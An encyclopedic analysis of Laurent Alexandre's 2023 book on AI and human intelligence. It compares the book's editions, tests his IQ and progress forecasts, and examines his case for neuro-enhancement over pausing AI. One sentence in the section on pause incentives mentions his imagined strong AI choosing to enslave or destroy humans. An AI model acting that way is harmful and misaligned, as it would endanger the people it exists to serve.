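# Laurent Alexandre's La guerre des intelligences à l'heure de ChatGPT (2023)

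## The 2017 book and what the 2023 edition changed

*La guerre des intelligences à l'heure de ChatGPT* ("The war of intelligences in the age of ChatGPT") is a 2023 book by the French surgeon, entrepreneur and essayist Laurent Alexandre about the competition between artificial intelligence (AI) and the human brain. Alexandre argues that machine intelligence is becoming almost free while human intelligence remains scarce and slow to produce. He thinks no moratorium on AI will hold, so first schools and then technologies that act directly on the brain will have to make people more intelligent. The book is a new edition of his 2017 book, which came out five years before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT.

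ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions and write. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a more capable model of the same kind. Alexandre had made much of his argument before either existed, and a good part of the 2023 book repeats that argument, updated to include ChatGPT.

### The author

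Alexandre (born 1960) trained as a urological surgeon, then took degrees at Sciences Po, the business school HEC and ENA, which for decades trained France's senior civil servants. Aspen France's profile *Laurent Alexandre* lists him as co-founder of Doctissimo, a health website for the general public. It started in 2000, and he sold it to the Lagardère group in 2008 for 139 million euros, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Laurent Alexandre, une personnalité multifacette* (2014). In 2010 he bought DNAVision, a Belgian DNA-sequencing company. By the time Le Quotidien du Médecin published *Portrait d'un transhumaniste iconoclaste*, he was a divisive media figure with a column in the weekly *L'Express* and a lecture on living for a thousand years that had drawn more than a million views.

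His first essay, *La mort de la mort* ("The death of death", 2011), was about what he calls NBIC: nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, fields he expects to merge. It brought him close to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to extend their lifespan and their physical and mental capacities. He kept some distance from transhumanist ideas when he spoke to the same newspaper for *Selon le Dr Laurent Alexandre, les nouveaux acteurs de la médecine vont tuer la mort*, but the geneticist Axel Kahn later described him as their ardent champion.

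In April 2018, Kahn and 20 other researchers published a piece in *Le Monde* criticizing Alexandre's statements on the heritability of intelligence. Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. A heritability of 50 percent therefore does not mean that genes supply half of any one person's intelligence.

### The argument of 2017

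JC Lattès published the first edition of *La guerre des intelligences* in September 2017, with a subtitle about how AI would revolutionise education. According to the publisher's summary, it takes thirty years to train an engineer or a radiologist but only a few hours to train an AI, while school has not changed in 250 years and still prepares children for yesterday's jobs.

Luc Picard, an emeritus professor of neuroradiology, retraced Alexandre's reasoning in *La Guerre des Intelligences* (2018), an article for the journal *Hegel*. For Alexandre, intelligence let humans dominate the world and is also "the mother of all inequalities". As evidence, he cites a 14-year gap in life expectancy between people with a low IQ and people with a very high one. (IQ is a test score that places a person relative to a human population, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation, or measure of spread, of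 usually 15.) He argues that school can do little about such gaps because DNA determines at least half of our intelligence, and family and school account for the rest. He therefore concludes that school is an obsolete technology. Picard thought that Alexandre had backed up these claims but that they needed qualifying. At least in Picard's wording, the claim about DNA conflates differences within a population with the make-up of each person's mind.

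Chapter 7, which Yahya Bouafi translated into Arabic as *التحول المفصلي الأول للمدرسة* (2024), sets out in detail what Alexandre wanted to replace the traditional school with. He writes that operating theatres changed almost completely between the early twentieth century and 2020, while in classrooms only the colour of the board changed. A teacher with twenty or more pupils has to pitch the lesson at the middle of the bell curve, so both the quickest and the slowest lose out. Alexandre writes that teaching in very small groups works better, but that societies could only ever afford it for an elite. Software that adapts exercises to each pupil's answers would give everybody a private tutor. He saw the beginnings of this in Khan Academy, a site of free video lessons with more than six million users by 2013, and in the American company Knewton, whose program already steered pupils towards the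 topics they needed to study.

Alexandre uses medicine as his model throughout. Doctors used to trust their intuition, and he gives the example of an early AIDS drug that the actor Rock Hudson took. Specialists were so sure of it that they did not want to test it. The authorities insisted on a placebo trial, and in Alexandre's account the patients on the drug died sooner. He argues that teaching is still where medicine was in the 1950s, so he wants randomised trials of teaching methods. He also wants teachers to study the brain, and cites a 2008–2009 survey in which 11 percent of trainee teachers in England thought that people could think without a brain.

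He then turns to DNA. In a 2013 British study, Shakeshaft and colleagues found a strong genetic influence on exam results at age 16 and recommended more personalised learning. Alexandre goes further and expects schools to adapt their teaching to each child's genome, sequenced at birth, and to recordings of brain activity. This is the weakest step in the chapter, because a link between genetic differences and exam results doesn't show that knowing a child's genome would help a teacher teach that child better. Alexandre asks for randomised trials of everything else in education, but he cites none here.

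The chapter also covers what children should learn. Alexandre sorts jobs by how much manual work and thinking they involve. He expected AI to take office work such as accounting first, and to severely affect radiologists and software developers by 2030. He thought cleaners and gardeners would be safe for longer, because a versatile robot cost more than a million dollars, and that people who combine invention with manual skill, such as great chefs, would be safest. So he opposed teaching every child to code. He pointed out that nobody expected all young people to become electricians when electricity spread in 1895, and argued that a child of ordinary talent would gain more from learning to read, summarise and criticise a text. According to Picard, he also wanted a new measure alongside IQ, a "quotient of complementarity with artificial intelligence".

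Alexandre also thinks that children's motivation depends heavily on their teachers' charisma, and he proposes that the organisers of TEDx talks train teachers. He calls the age of educational technology "brief" for two reasons. Schools would welcome the new tools and realise only later that the tools were going to replace them. Better teaching would also not be enough to keep up with AI, so the next stage would be neuro-enhancement, which means raising intelligence by acting on the brain or on embryos. He wrote that classrooms might close for good in the fifty years after the first of these changes.

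### The new edition

The 2023 hardback is about two fifths longer than the 2017 one, at 473 pages compared with 339. The paperbacks grew in the same proportion, from 381 pages in *La guerre des intelligences* (2019) to 538 in *La Guerre des intelligences à l'heure de ChatGPT* (2024). The subtitle no longer mentions education. The French defence ministry's digital library files the 2017 and 2019 volumes under education, the 2023 hardback under artificial intelligence and the 2024 paperback under social change.

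The library's record of *La guerre des intelligences* (2023) gives the year of publication but not the month. Olivier Jehin's long review in Agence Europe, also titled *La guerre des intelligences*, quotes the book and follows its account of Elon Musk up to the launch of Musk's company X.AI on 14 April 2023. Alexandre was therefore probably still working on the text in the second half of April, a month or more after GPT-4 came out.

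Idalina Lopes translated the new edition into Portuguese for the Brazilian publisher Manole as *A guerra das inteligências na era do ChatGPT* (2024). Its table of contents lists 22 chapters in seven parts. Alexandre begins with a short history of AI, from the false promises of 1956–2011 through the breakthrough of deep learning (the training of many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data) in 2012 to the arrival of ChatGPT in 2022. He calls ChatGPT "a weak AI, revolutionary but unconscious" in a heading in the second chapter. He uses "weak AI" to mean AI without consciousness, however capable, and "strong AI" to mean a possible future AI that is aware of itself.

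He then turns to Europe in a part titled "The hysterical depression of the European". One heading refers to a religious war between Gaia and Homo Deus, the historian Yuval Noah Harari's name for humans with godlike technical powers. Two chapters on political ecology follow, with headings about "green gurus" and "totalitarianism painted green". The next part is about geopolitical rivalry and opens with the claim that the third world war has already begun. Agence Europe quotes Alexandre on this subject as saying that Europe is on the menu of the winners of the knowledge economy and that the slogan "no robot killers" is suicide. After a chapter against low technology, another part looks to the end of the century. One of its chapters is titled "2100: we are not going to roast!", and Alexandre claims in a heading there that managing sea levels will be easy in the age of AI.

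School, the subject of the 2017 subtitle, does not get its own part until page 187 of the translation, past the halfway point. Alexandre divides its future into periods. He expects ChatGPT to force a first transformation on schools in 2025–2040, and five chapters cover intelligence, its inheritance, jobs and teaching. For 2040–2060 he describes a "transhumanist school", with brain implants and genetic selection. The last part, "Educating Homo Deus", covers the period after 2060. In it he asks whether humanity is in mortal danger, whether the world will unite in the face of AI, and how people can hold on to the real world and to their bodies.

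### What Alexandre kept and what he added

Much of this was already in the 2017 book. In his review of that book, Picard mentions intelligence as the mother of inequalities, the "suicidal" taboo on IQ and the idea that everything happens before birth, all of which return as headings in 2023. The chapter "three scenarios for a future" has kept its title and at least one of its phrases, since both Picard and Agence Europe quote Alexandre on the "Amish of intelligence", the people who will refuse enhancement and remain a minority. Both editions close with a chapter he calls the guiding thread, on the need to democratise biological intelligence. The postface, addressed to his own children in 2017, has become a "Letter to the ChatGPT generation". In 2017 Alexandre was already imagining a self-aware machine with free will, so his worry about conscious AI predates the success of ChatGPT.

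The chapter on educational technology is the clearest example of an old argument adapted to ChatGPT. Its 2017 title was "The first metamorphosis of school: the brief era of edtechs", and the 2023 title adds at the start that ChatGPT will bring this metamorphosis forward. "Do we still need a classroom?" became "Will ChatGPT eliminate the classroom?". In 2017 Alexandre described MOOCs, free online courses open to anyone, as a transitional form with almost no interaction. He predicted programs that would ask pupils questions, explain things and find examples to suit them. ChatGPT fits that description well, and a heading in the 2023 edition describes MOOCs merging with it.

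The 2023 edition adds ChatGPT to the title and presents it as an accelerator, yet its timetable starts five years later than the original's. In 2017 Alexandre expected the personalisation of teaching to start in 2020, whereas the new edition places the first metamorphosis in 2025–2040. The new edition also keeps the comparison with medicine. Agence Europe reports Alexandre's point that almost nothing has changed in classrooms over the last century, while everything has changed in operating theatres. In an article for Revue Politique he is harsher, calling school as archaic as the medicine of 1750.

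The chapters on Europe, ecology and geopolitics are harder to date. Neither Picard nor the publisher's 2017 summary mentions ecology, which suggests that Alexandre added those chapters later. The numbering is consistent with this. The chapter on educational technology moved from seventh in 2017 to fourteenth in 2023, and seven chapters, numbers 3 to 9, come between the history of AI and the parts on school. He may have inserted those seven as a block.

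They cannot all be new, though, unless he also cut heavily elsewhere. They fill about two fifths of the Brazilian volume, and adding that much to an otherwise unchanged book would have made it about two thirds longer, much more than it actually grew. Some of their themes go back to 2017. Picard reports Alexandre's complaint that France was an underdeveloped country in AI, and his concern for protecting the brain against manipulation, which is now a heading in chapter 9. Other material may come from the years in between. The headings on democracy in chapter 3 share a theme with *L'IA va-t-elle aussi tuer la démocratie*, which European Scientist's *A conversation with Laurent Alexandre* introduces as his latest book. One of these headings concerns the Yellow Vests, a French protest movement that began only in November 2018.

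GPT-4 is the clearest example of a subject that did not exist in 2017. The first chapter has headings on researchers' struggle to understand why the model is so intelligent, how it challenges our definition of intelligence, and OpenAI's turn to secrecy ("OpenAI has become ClosedAI"). Alexandre also discusses the faults of language models. In a line quoted by Agence Europe, he writes that ChatGPT makes things up "with disconcerting aplomb" when it does not know a subject.

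The opponent has also become more specific. In the publisher's 2017 summary, it was AI in general, funded by American and Chinese technology giants. In the 2023 summary, it is the project of one man, OpenAI head Sam Altman, to build a superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to compete with our brains. Alexandre also uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that exceeds humans in every dimension.

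## How fast Alexandre says AI is advancing

Alexandre's argument depends on AI improving quickly, because schools would otherwise have time to adapt. In 2023 he wrote in Revue Politique that GPT-4 had a verbal IQ of 155 in April of that year, higher than 99.989 percent of French people, and that ChatGPT was gaining 3 IQ points a month. He expected "GPT5 or GPT6" to come out within eighteen months, and a social crisis as soon as GPT-5 was widely used.

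In a heading in the book's thirteenth chapter, Alexandre similarly predicts that GPT-5 will be smarter than 80 percent of the French and that this will cause a social crisis. In another heading, he claims that no job is immune to ChatGPT, a bleaker view than in 2017, when he thought cleaners and gardeners would be safe for longer. The heading after the one on GPT-5 mentions Peter and the wolf, so he presumably expected some readers to accuse him of crying wolf.

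The two percentages are hard to reconcile. A person smarter than 80 percent of the population has an IQ of about 113, so a model with an IQ of 155 would have passed that mark well before GPT-5. Alexandre may have meant something broader than verbal test scores in the heading. If so, the 155 is weak evidence of how intelligent he thought GPT-4 was overall.

He had already given the IQ figures on 19 June 2023 at a Paris conference attended by leading members of the Rassemblement National, Marine Le Pen's party. According to the proceedings, the Patriots for Europe Foundation's *Relever le défi de l'intelligence artificielle en Europe*, he also said only 20,000 French people had a higher verbal IQ than GPT-4. But 0.011 percent of 68 million people is about 7,500. The slip doesn't affect his argument, though it suggests he took the two numbers from different sources.

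### Where the IQ of 155 comes from

Alexandre doesn't name a source for the IQ of 155 in the article or the talk. It probably comes from Eka Roivainen, a psychologist at Oulu University Hospital in Finland, who wrote about testing ChatGPT in Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered* (2023). Roivainen used the third edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which has six verbal and five nonverbal subtests. ChatGPT took the five verbal subtests that work in writing: vocabulary, similarities, comprehension, general information and arithmetic. It got the maximum score on similarities and information and solved every arithmetic problem. Roivainen estimated its verbal IQ at 155 from these five subtests, which is higher than 99.9 percent of the 2,450 Americans whose results set the scale.

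Alexandre's account of this test differs from the original in several details. Roivainen writes "ChatGPT" throughout and never mentions GPT-4. The only dated exchange in the article is from 21 March 2023, a week after GPT-4 came out, when the free version of ChatGPT still ran on GPT-3.5, so the score may be GPT-3.5's. The comparison group was also American, while Alexandre compares the model with the French.

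Alexandre's percentage is also more precise than the data allow. In a group of 2,450 people, only two or three would score above the 99.9th percentile, and most likely nobody would have an IQ above 155. The extra digits in 99.989 can only come from the bell curve that psychologists fit to the scores, which puts 155 at about the 99.988th percentile.

The book also leaves out Roivainen's doubts about the result. ChatGPT failed the simple riddle "What is the first name of the father of Sebastian's children?", answering that it couldn't tell which Sebastian was meant. Roivainen thinks such failures, alongside such a high score, indicate that IQ tests alone can't measure some aspects of intelligence.

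### Why a human IQ may not carry over to a model

Psychologists can sum up a person's abilities in one number because human abilities tend to be correlated. People who are good at defining words are usually better than average at puzzles and at remembering digits too, so a short test can indicate many skills it doesn't measure. Roivainen relied on this correlation in suggesting that ChatGPT's verbal score made it look very intelligent in general. But the correlation comes from human test-takers, and there was no evidence that it held for language models. ChatGPT's failure on the riddle is a reason to doubt it, since a person with a verbal IQ of 155 would be very unlikely to miss the answer.

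*Debunking LLM "IQ Test" Results* (2023), by a former clinical psychologist, raises a related objection and calls the claim of a high IQ "nonsense and clickbait at best". The designers of IQ tests assume that the person has an ordinary human working memory and hasn't seen the questions before. A language model doesn't hold information in mind as a person does, and it may have read the questions, or close variants of them, during training. The scoring probably helped ChatGPT too. Fuller definitions earn more points on the vocabulary subtest, and ChatGPT's answers were so long that Roivainen started cutting them off. Roivainen had once taken the test and scored a little lower, mainly because of very brief answers.

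The scores are still informative. *Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023) describes how the psychologist Taylor Webb gave GPT-3 abstract problems of the kind found in IQ tests. It got many of them right, which Webb said upended every expectation. But a small change to a test could make a model's score fall sharply, whereas people who do well on one test usually do well on a similar one. Roivainen's result is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT could answer these five kinds of question very well in early 2023, but much weaker evidence that it was more intelligent than nearly everyone in France.

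### Three points a month

Alexandre gives only one score, but calculating a rate of improvement requires at least two on the same test. Roivainen's test could hardly have provided a useful second score, because ChatGPT already had full marks on parts of it.

Alexandre made one comparison over time in the talk, saying that GPT-3 had ranked among the worst 10 percent of candidates in the American bar exam and GPT-4 among the best 10 percent. If the candidates' results follow a bell curve, that is a jump of about 2.6 standard deviations, or 38 IQ points. GPT-3 came out 33 months before GPT-4, so the gain would be a little over 1 point a month. But if the weaker model was GPT-3.5, which powered ChatGPT at its launch in November 2022, the gain would be about 11 points a month. The estimated rate therefore depends heavily on which model is compared with GPT-4.

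The claim also stops making sense if one extends it. IQ describes a person's rank among other people, and among 8 billion people the bell curve predicts a highest IQ of about 195. At 3 points a month from April 2023, ChatGPT would have reached that level by mid-2024. By December 2026 its IQ would be 287, or 12.5 standard deviations above the mean. The curve predicts fewer than one such person in 10^35, and only about 10^11 people have ever lived. A model could keep improving after it outperformed everybody on a test, but IQ points could no longer measure the improvement.

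Alexandre has since raised his estimate. *Laurent Alexandre and the Exponential Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast summary of a talk he gave in January 2025, puts AI's gain at 1 IQ point every 4.5 days, or nearly 7 points a month.

### The forecasts he borrowed from Huang and Altman

For his longer-term forecasts, Alexandre relied on the heads of two companies with a commercial interest in AI. In the talk, he cited the head of the chipmaker Nvidia as saying that language models would have a million times the intelligence of GPT-4 in 2032. In Revue Politique he was more careful and wrote that AI would be a million times "more powerful" than ChatGPT in ten years. The article came after the talk, since it mentions an event from the end of July 2023.

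Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made a narrower forecast, about the speed of computation, on a call with investors in February 2023. According to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, he hoped for progress in chips, networks, operating systems and algorithms, and then said, "I believe we're going to accelerate AI by another million x." The press applied this forecast to the models themselves, as in PC Gamer's *Nvidia predicts AI models one million times more powerful than ChatGPT within 10 years*, though that article added "in AI processing terms at least". Alexandre dropped this qualification, and in the talk he also spoke of intelligence instead of power.

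The other forecast came from Altman, who suggested on social media on 26 February 2023 that a new Moore's law might start soon, with the amount of intelligence in the universe doubling every 18 months. (The original Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) LDCloud's *The father of ChatGPT proposed a new Moore's Law* (2023) reports that an AI scientist at Meta found the statement too vague to take seriously, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus replied that the hype, not intelligence, was doubling every 18 months. Alexandre drops Altman's "might", applies the doubling to the Earth instead of the universe, and attributes nearly all of the growth to AI.

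Alexandre cites the two forecasts one after the other, but they imply very different speeds. Altman's doubling every 18 months amounts to about a hundredfold increase in ten years. Huang's millionfold increase over the same period requires doubling every six months, and the result is 10,000 times larger than Altman's. According to LDCloud, Huang had made the same contrast, saying that Moore's law at its best delivered a hundredfold gain in a decade while Nvidia had made AI processing a million times faster. Huang meant computation and Altman didn't say how to measure intelligence, so the forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, but they also can't both support a claim about how intelligent AI will be.

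Faster computation also doesn't make a model proportionally more intelligent. Altman later wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, according to PC Gamer's *In a mere decade everyone on Earth will be capable of accomplishing more*. If that is right, each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of intelligence. A millionfold increase would add about six times that amount, which could matter a great deal but would not make the model a million times more intelligent.

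Altman's figures do support another of Alexandre's claims, that machine intelligence is becoming almost free. Altman said the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. The price per token (a short piece of text) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and its successor GPT-4o in mid-2024. Huang's millionfold gain in a decade would require only a fourfold improvement each year.

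### Four scenarios for AI

In the June 2023 talk, Alexandre described four ways AI might develop. It might hit a "glass ceiling", with limited progress beyond GPT-4. It might progress quickly without reaching AGI. It might reach AGI, the scenario he said AI experts favoured. Or it might become a superintelligence, millions of times more intelligent than a human brain. He thought AGI would change civilisation, while superintelligence would change what it is to be human and justify implants like those from Elon Musk's Neuralink to keep people competitive.

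Alexandre thought that AGI was probably only a few years away. He claimed that experts agreed about the speed of progress but disagreed about whether it would lead to a new Enlightenment or a dystopia. He cited Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI, as an optimist, and Musk and Harari as pessimists. But a few lines earlier he had said only that "certain experts" were convinced, rightly or wrongly, that AGI was close.

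For superintelligence, Alexandre again relied on Altman, saying Altman was absolutely convinced it would arrive before 2032. Altman was more cautious in public. In May 2023, he and two OpenAI colleagues called it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. Eleven days before Alexandre's talk, *Even OpenAI CEO Sam Altman thinks people are going a little too crazy* (Prakash, 2023) quoted Altman as calling AI "wildly overhyped in the short term". Altman later predicted that superintelligence might come "in a few thousand days" (3,000 days is a little over eight years) but could take longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age" will bring "next leap in prosperity"*.

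### What has happened since

Alexandre was right to expect fast progress. On 20 February 2023 Jean-Noël Barrot, the French minister for the digital transition, called ChatGPT an "approximate parrot", a phrase that has aged badly. Alexandre compared this to calling the atomic bomb a damp squib on the day of Hiroshima, and he accused the government of total denial. That was unfair to Barrot, who in the same remarks also called ChatGPT a fascinating tool and urged schools to bring such tools gradually into their teaching, according to Diario de Los Andes' *ChatGPT, un loro aproximado para el responsable francés de Transición Digital*.

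The best evidence for Alexandre comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI models using measures other than IQ. It tracks their "time horizon", the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. Huang's forecast implies a slower doubling, every six months, but it concerns computing speed rather than task length.

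Mathematics is another example. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In October OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Such results rule out the "glass ceiling" at the level of GPT-4.

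Whether AI has reached AGI depends on the definition. OpenAI declared "Welcome to the AGI era" when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The company claimed that the model meaningfully approximates AGI, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. Alexandre defines AGI more strictly, as an AI that exceeds humans in every dimension. OpenAI's own *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. An AI that met Alexandre's definition would do much better than that, so in his terms the world is still in the scenario of fast progress without AGI.

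His dates were too early. The eighteen months he gave, counted from the end of July 2023, ended in January 2025. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, about half a year late (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-5*, 2025). OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 to all ChatGPT users on 7 October 2026, more than a year and a half late. Some of his short-term predictions were less accurate. In the talk he said that a range of robots running GPT-4 and GPT-5 would go on sale in early autumn 2023, almost two years before GPT-5 came out. He also repeated a forecast, which he attributed to Bill Gates, that by 2025 parents would no longer rely on teachers to teach their children to read. In September 2026 New York City announced a ban on generative AI use by elementary and middle school students (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*).

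The forecast of a social crisis has held up worst so far. Alexandre expected companies to go bankrupt if their managers spent three days on what GPT-5 could do in 12 seconds. METR's horizon of 27 hours means models now succeed about half the time on tasks that take people roughly three working days, but they reached that level more than a year after GPT-5. GPT-5 had been out for sixteen months by December 2026, yet US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs, cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), counted 208,000 layoffs that US companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in an economy with some 160 million jobs.

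These figures are only an indirect test of a forecast about France, and they don't show that jobs are safe. Hiring in the United States has stalled, and Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Only a quarter of US businesses use AI, so it may yet have a larger effect. But Alexandre tied the crisis to the arrival of GPT-5, and he seems to have underestimated how long companies take to reorganise their work around a new model.

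## The argument for raising human intelligence instead of pausing AI

Alexandre thinks nobody will be able to slow AI down, so people will have to become more intelligent. He spreads the reasoning over the book, his Revue Politique article and his talk in Paris. It amounts to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Artificial intelligence is becoming abundant and nearly free.
2. In a knowledge economy, cognitive ability decides who has income and power.
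3. Rivalry between states and between firms will defeat any moratorium on AI.
4. School barely narrows the gaps in cognitive ability.
5. Genes explain more than half of those gaps.
6. The state must therefore equalise intelligence by neuro-enhancement.

### Cheap machines and valuable brains (premises 1 and 2)

Falling prices support the first premise, but a low price doesn't give everybody a share of the power, as Alexandre himself points out. In passages quoted in Agence Europe's review, *La guerre des intelligences*, he writes that controlling ChatGPT makes OpenAI and Microsoft very powerful, and that consumers are AI's "useful idiots" because their searches and photographs supply its training data.

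Alexandre supports the second premise in Revue Politique, where he argues that differences in cognitive ability lead to explosive differences in income, influence and status, and that a high IQ is the main defence in the world to come. Larivée (2009) had already argued in *Des classes sociales aux classes cognitives* that cognitive skills now matter more than social class for getting a prestigious job, but that was long before machines could do much of the thinking. Cheap AI could make human intelligence worth less, because things usually lose value when a nearly free substitute replaces them.

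The two premises are compatible only if intelligent people complement AI instead of competing with it. Alexandre thinks they can. In the talk, he said that technical knowledge now stays useful for less than five years on average, so people with a broad general education will adapt best. The philosopher Olivier Rey, who debated him at the same conference, said that someone with no school-leaving certificate but three years' study of how to use AI would use it better than someone with a doctorate in the humanities. He also described metalworkers at the Cherbourg naval shipyard who use sledgehammers to finish curving steel plates to the nearest millimetre. If Rey is right, training and manual skill protect people too, not only IQ, and the second premise is too strong.

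### Why Alexandre expects any pause to fail (premise 3)

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In a written question to the government, the French MP Ardouin raised the letter's concerns and repeated its warning that even the creators of these systems could not reliably control them.

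Other commentators distrusted the signatories. Globernance's *Moratoire artificiel* (2023) suggested that they might be an alliance of losers who would gain from a slower race, but noted that a pause would also benefit companies that already had large models. It singled out Musk, an early signatory who had dismantled the ethics committees in his own companies. Musk launched a competitor to ChatGPT within a month of the letter. The analyst Thierry Berthier, whose argument appears in European Scientist's *ChatGPT, un nouvel outil au service de l'algorithmocratie*, thought the race would continue with or without a moratorium.

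A simple game shows why. Two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to pause AI development or race. Each cell below gives A's result and then B's, using invented numbers where higher is better.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B pauses (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they could get by pausing together. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing course alone.

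In the talk, Alexandre said that banning AI would leave French children with Mandarin as their first language and French as an optional regional one. He also opposes giving up AI weapons. "Disarming in the era of AI would be guaranteed colonisation", he writes in the book, and he warns of a "Munich of military AI", a reference to the 1938 agreement in which Britain and France gave way to Hitler. He expects that by 2040 no parents will send their children to fight killer robots, so a country without such robots would have no defence. Rey agreed with him that countries are in a race over AI, and compared one that falls behind to nineteenth-century China, which Britain defeated in the Opium Wars.

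These are good arguments against disarming alone, but they don't rule out an agreement that binds both sides. Suppose A and B can each detect whether the other has broken the pause, and sanctions reduce the cheater's payoff by 2 points. Racing alone then yields 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from pausing together. Pausing together becomes a Nash equilibrium, but racing together remains one too, so the two states would still need enough trust to move from racing to pausing.

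The danger of AI also changes the incentives, because a state gains nothing by winning a race that kills its own population. Alexandre takes this danger seriously. In the book, he imagines a future strong AI deciding whether to enslave humans or destroy them. In the talk, he mentioned Harari's doubts about humanity's survival and a May 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. The statement, signed by Altman and Bill Gates, ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But he also said that growing alarm had led to a phase of hysteria that made reasonable debate difficult, and he called AI inevitable. He never explains why the threat of extinction would not give rivals a reason to cooperate.

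Genetics offers an example of technological restraint. *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (Meyer, Tan et al., 2023) reports that about 70 countries do not permit editing genes that children would inherit, and that the only known cases are three children in China. The comparison with AI is limited, because editing embryos gives a state no quick advantage over its rivals.

Alexandre was right that the pause proposed in 2023 would not happen, but one failed proposal for a voluntary pause is weak evidence that every agreement will fail.

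### How much schools can narrow the gaps (premise 4)

Alexandre's main evidence about schools comes from a French reform that began in September 2017, halving the size of first-year primary classes (for children aged about six) in the most disadvantaged school networks. In Revue Politique, he reports a gain of 0.08 standard deviations in French and 0.13 in mathematics, and calls this a very weak effect for an enormous cost.

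Both figures match the Ministère de l'Éducation nationale's *Dédoublement des classes de CP en éducation prioritaire renforcée* (2019). The ministry tested 15,000 pupils in 408 schools at the start and end of the year, and compared those in small classes with socially similar pupils in ordinary ones. Alexandre also writes that the share of pupils in very great difficulty fell from 40 to 37 percent in French and from 40 to 34 percent in mathematics, but the last figure should be 35 percent. The ministry counted 24,000 such pupils out of 60,000, and estimated that the reform reduced this number by 2,000 in French and 3,000 in mathematics.

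Whether these effects are small depends on the comparison. Charpentier (2026), in *Réduction de la taille de classe en éducation prioritaire*, reports that two years in small classes produced a gain equal to 16 percent of the initial gap with pupils outside disadvantaged networks in French, and 38 percent in mathematics. The mathematics result is good, but when the first of these pupils entered secondary school, at about 11, researchers found no statistically significant benefit in either subject for the group as a whole. The pandemic may have wiped out some of the gains, and later pupils, who have had a third year in small classes, may do better. For now, this evidence supports Alexandre more strongly than the figures he had in 2023.

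This evidence concerns only one reform, though. The ministry's 2019 document also describes a programme that trains groups of four pupils in the sounds of language. One study estimated that it raised reading fluency by 0.2 standard deviations and comprehension by 0.3, well above the effect of smaller classes. Teaching methods may therefore matter more than class size.

### Rey's case for learning away from AI

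At the June 2023 conference, Alexandre said that children should spend at least an hour a day on GPT-4, and Rey replied that he thought exactly the opposite. Rey argued that children should first learn without AI so that they can use it well later. In his view, technology enriches people who are already intellectually rich and impoverishes the rest.

Rey's main reason was that people need solid knowledge to judge a machine's answers. ChatGPT answered correctly when asked about Fermat's last theorem. But when asked about "Fermat's middle theorem", which does not exist, it invented one, stating that there is always a prime number between two consecutive whole numbers. This is false, since there is no whole number between 3 and 4, for example. Rey also borrowed the philosopher Simone Weil's idea that education chiefly develops the capacity for attention. He thought early and constant contact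 with AI would prevent this capacity from developing.

Rey's other evidence was weaker. He said that Vietnamese and Chinese candidates had overtaken French ones in the entrance exams for the École polytechnique, and credited their old-fashioned schooling. But students who apply to an elite school abroad are hardly typical of their countries. He also mentioned Silicon Valley's technology-free schools. Alexandre answered that these were very rare and that people greatly exaggerated their importance.

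Alexandre said that Rey had misunderstood him. He wanted children to read a great deal, get an excellent general education, and master the AI tools that every worker would have to use. He also said that using GPT-4 well was as difficult as the mathematics needed to enter Polytechnique. This brings the two men much closer, since both want broadly educated adults who can use AI. They still disagree about when children should start using it, and Alexandre didn't answer Rey's point that early use might prevent children from learning what they need to use it well.

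### What heritability can and cannot show (premise 5)

Alexandre repeats in Revue Politique that DNA determines more than 50 percent of our intelligence, citing the geneticist Robert Plomin. He adds that 64 percent of differences in reading ability are genetic. He therefore concludes that the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who attributed such differences to family culture, had cause and effect backwards. In Alexandre's view, middle-class children read well because they inherited good genes, not because their parents own books.

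Percentages like these usually come from twins. Identical twins share practically all their DNA and fraternal twins about half of what varies between people, so researchers attribute the extra resemblance of identical twins to genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* gives the standard formula, in which r is the correlation between twins:

heritability = 2 × (r for identical twins − r for fraternal twins)

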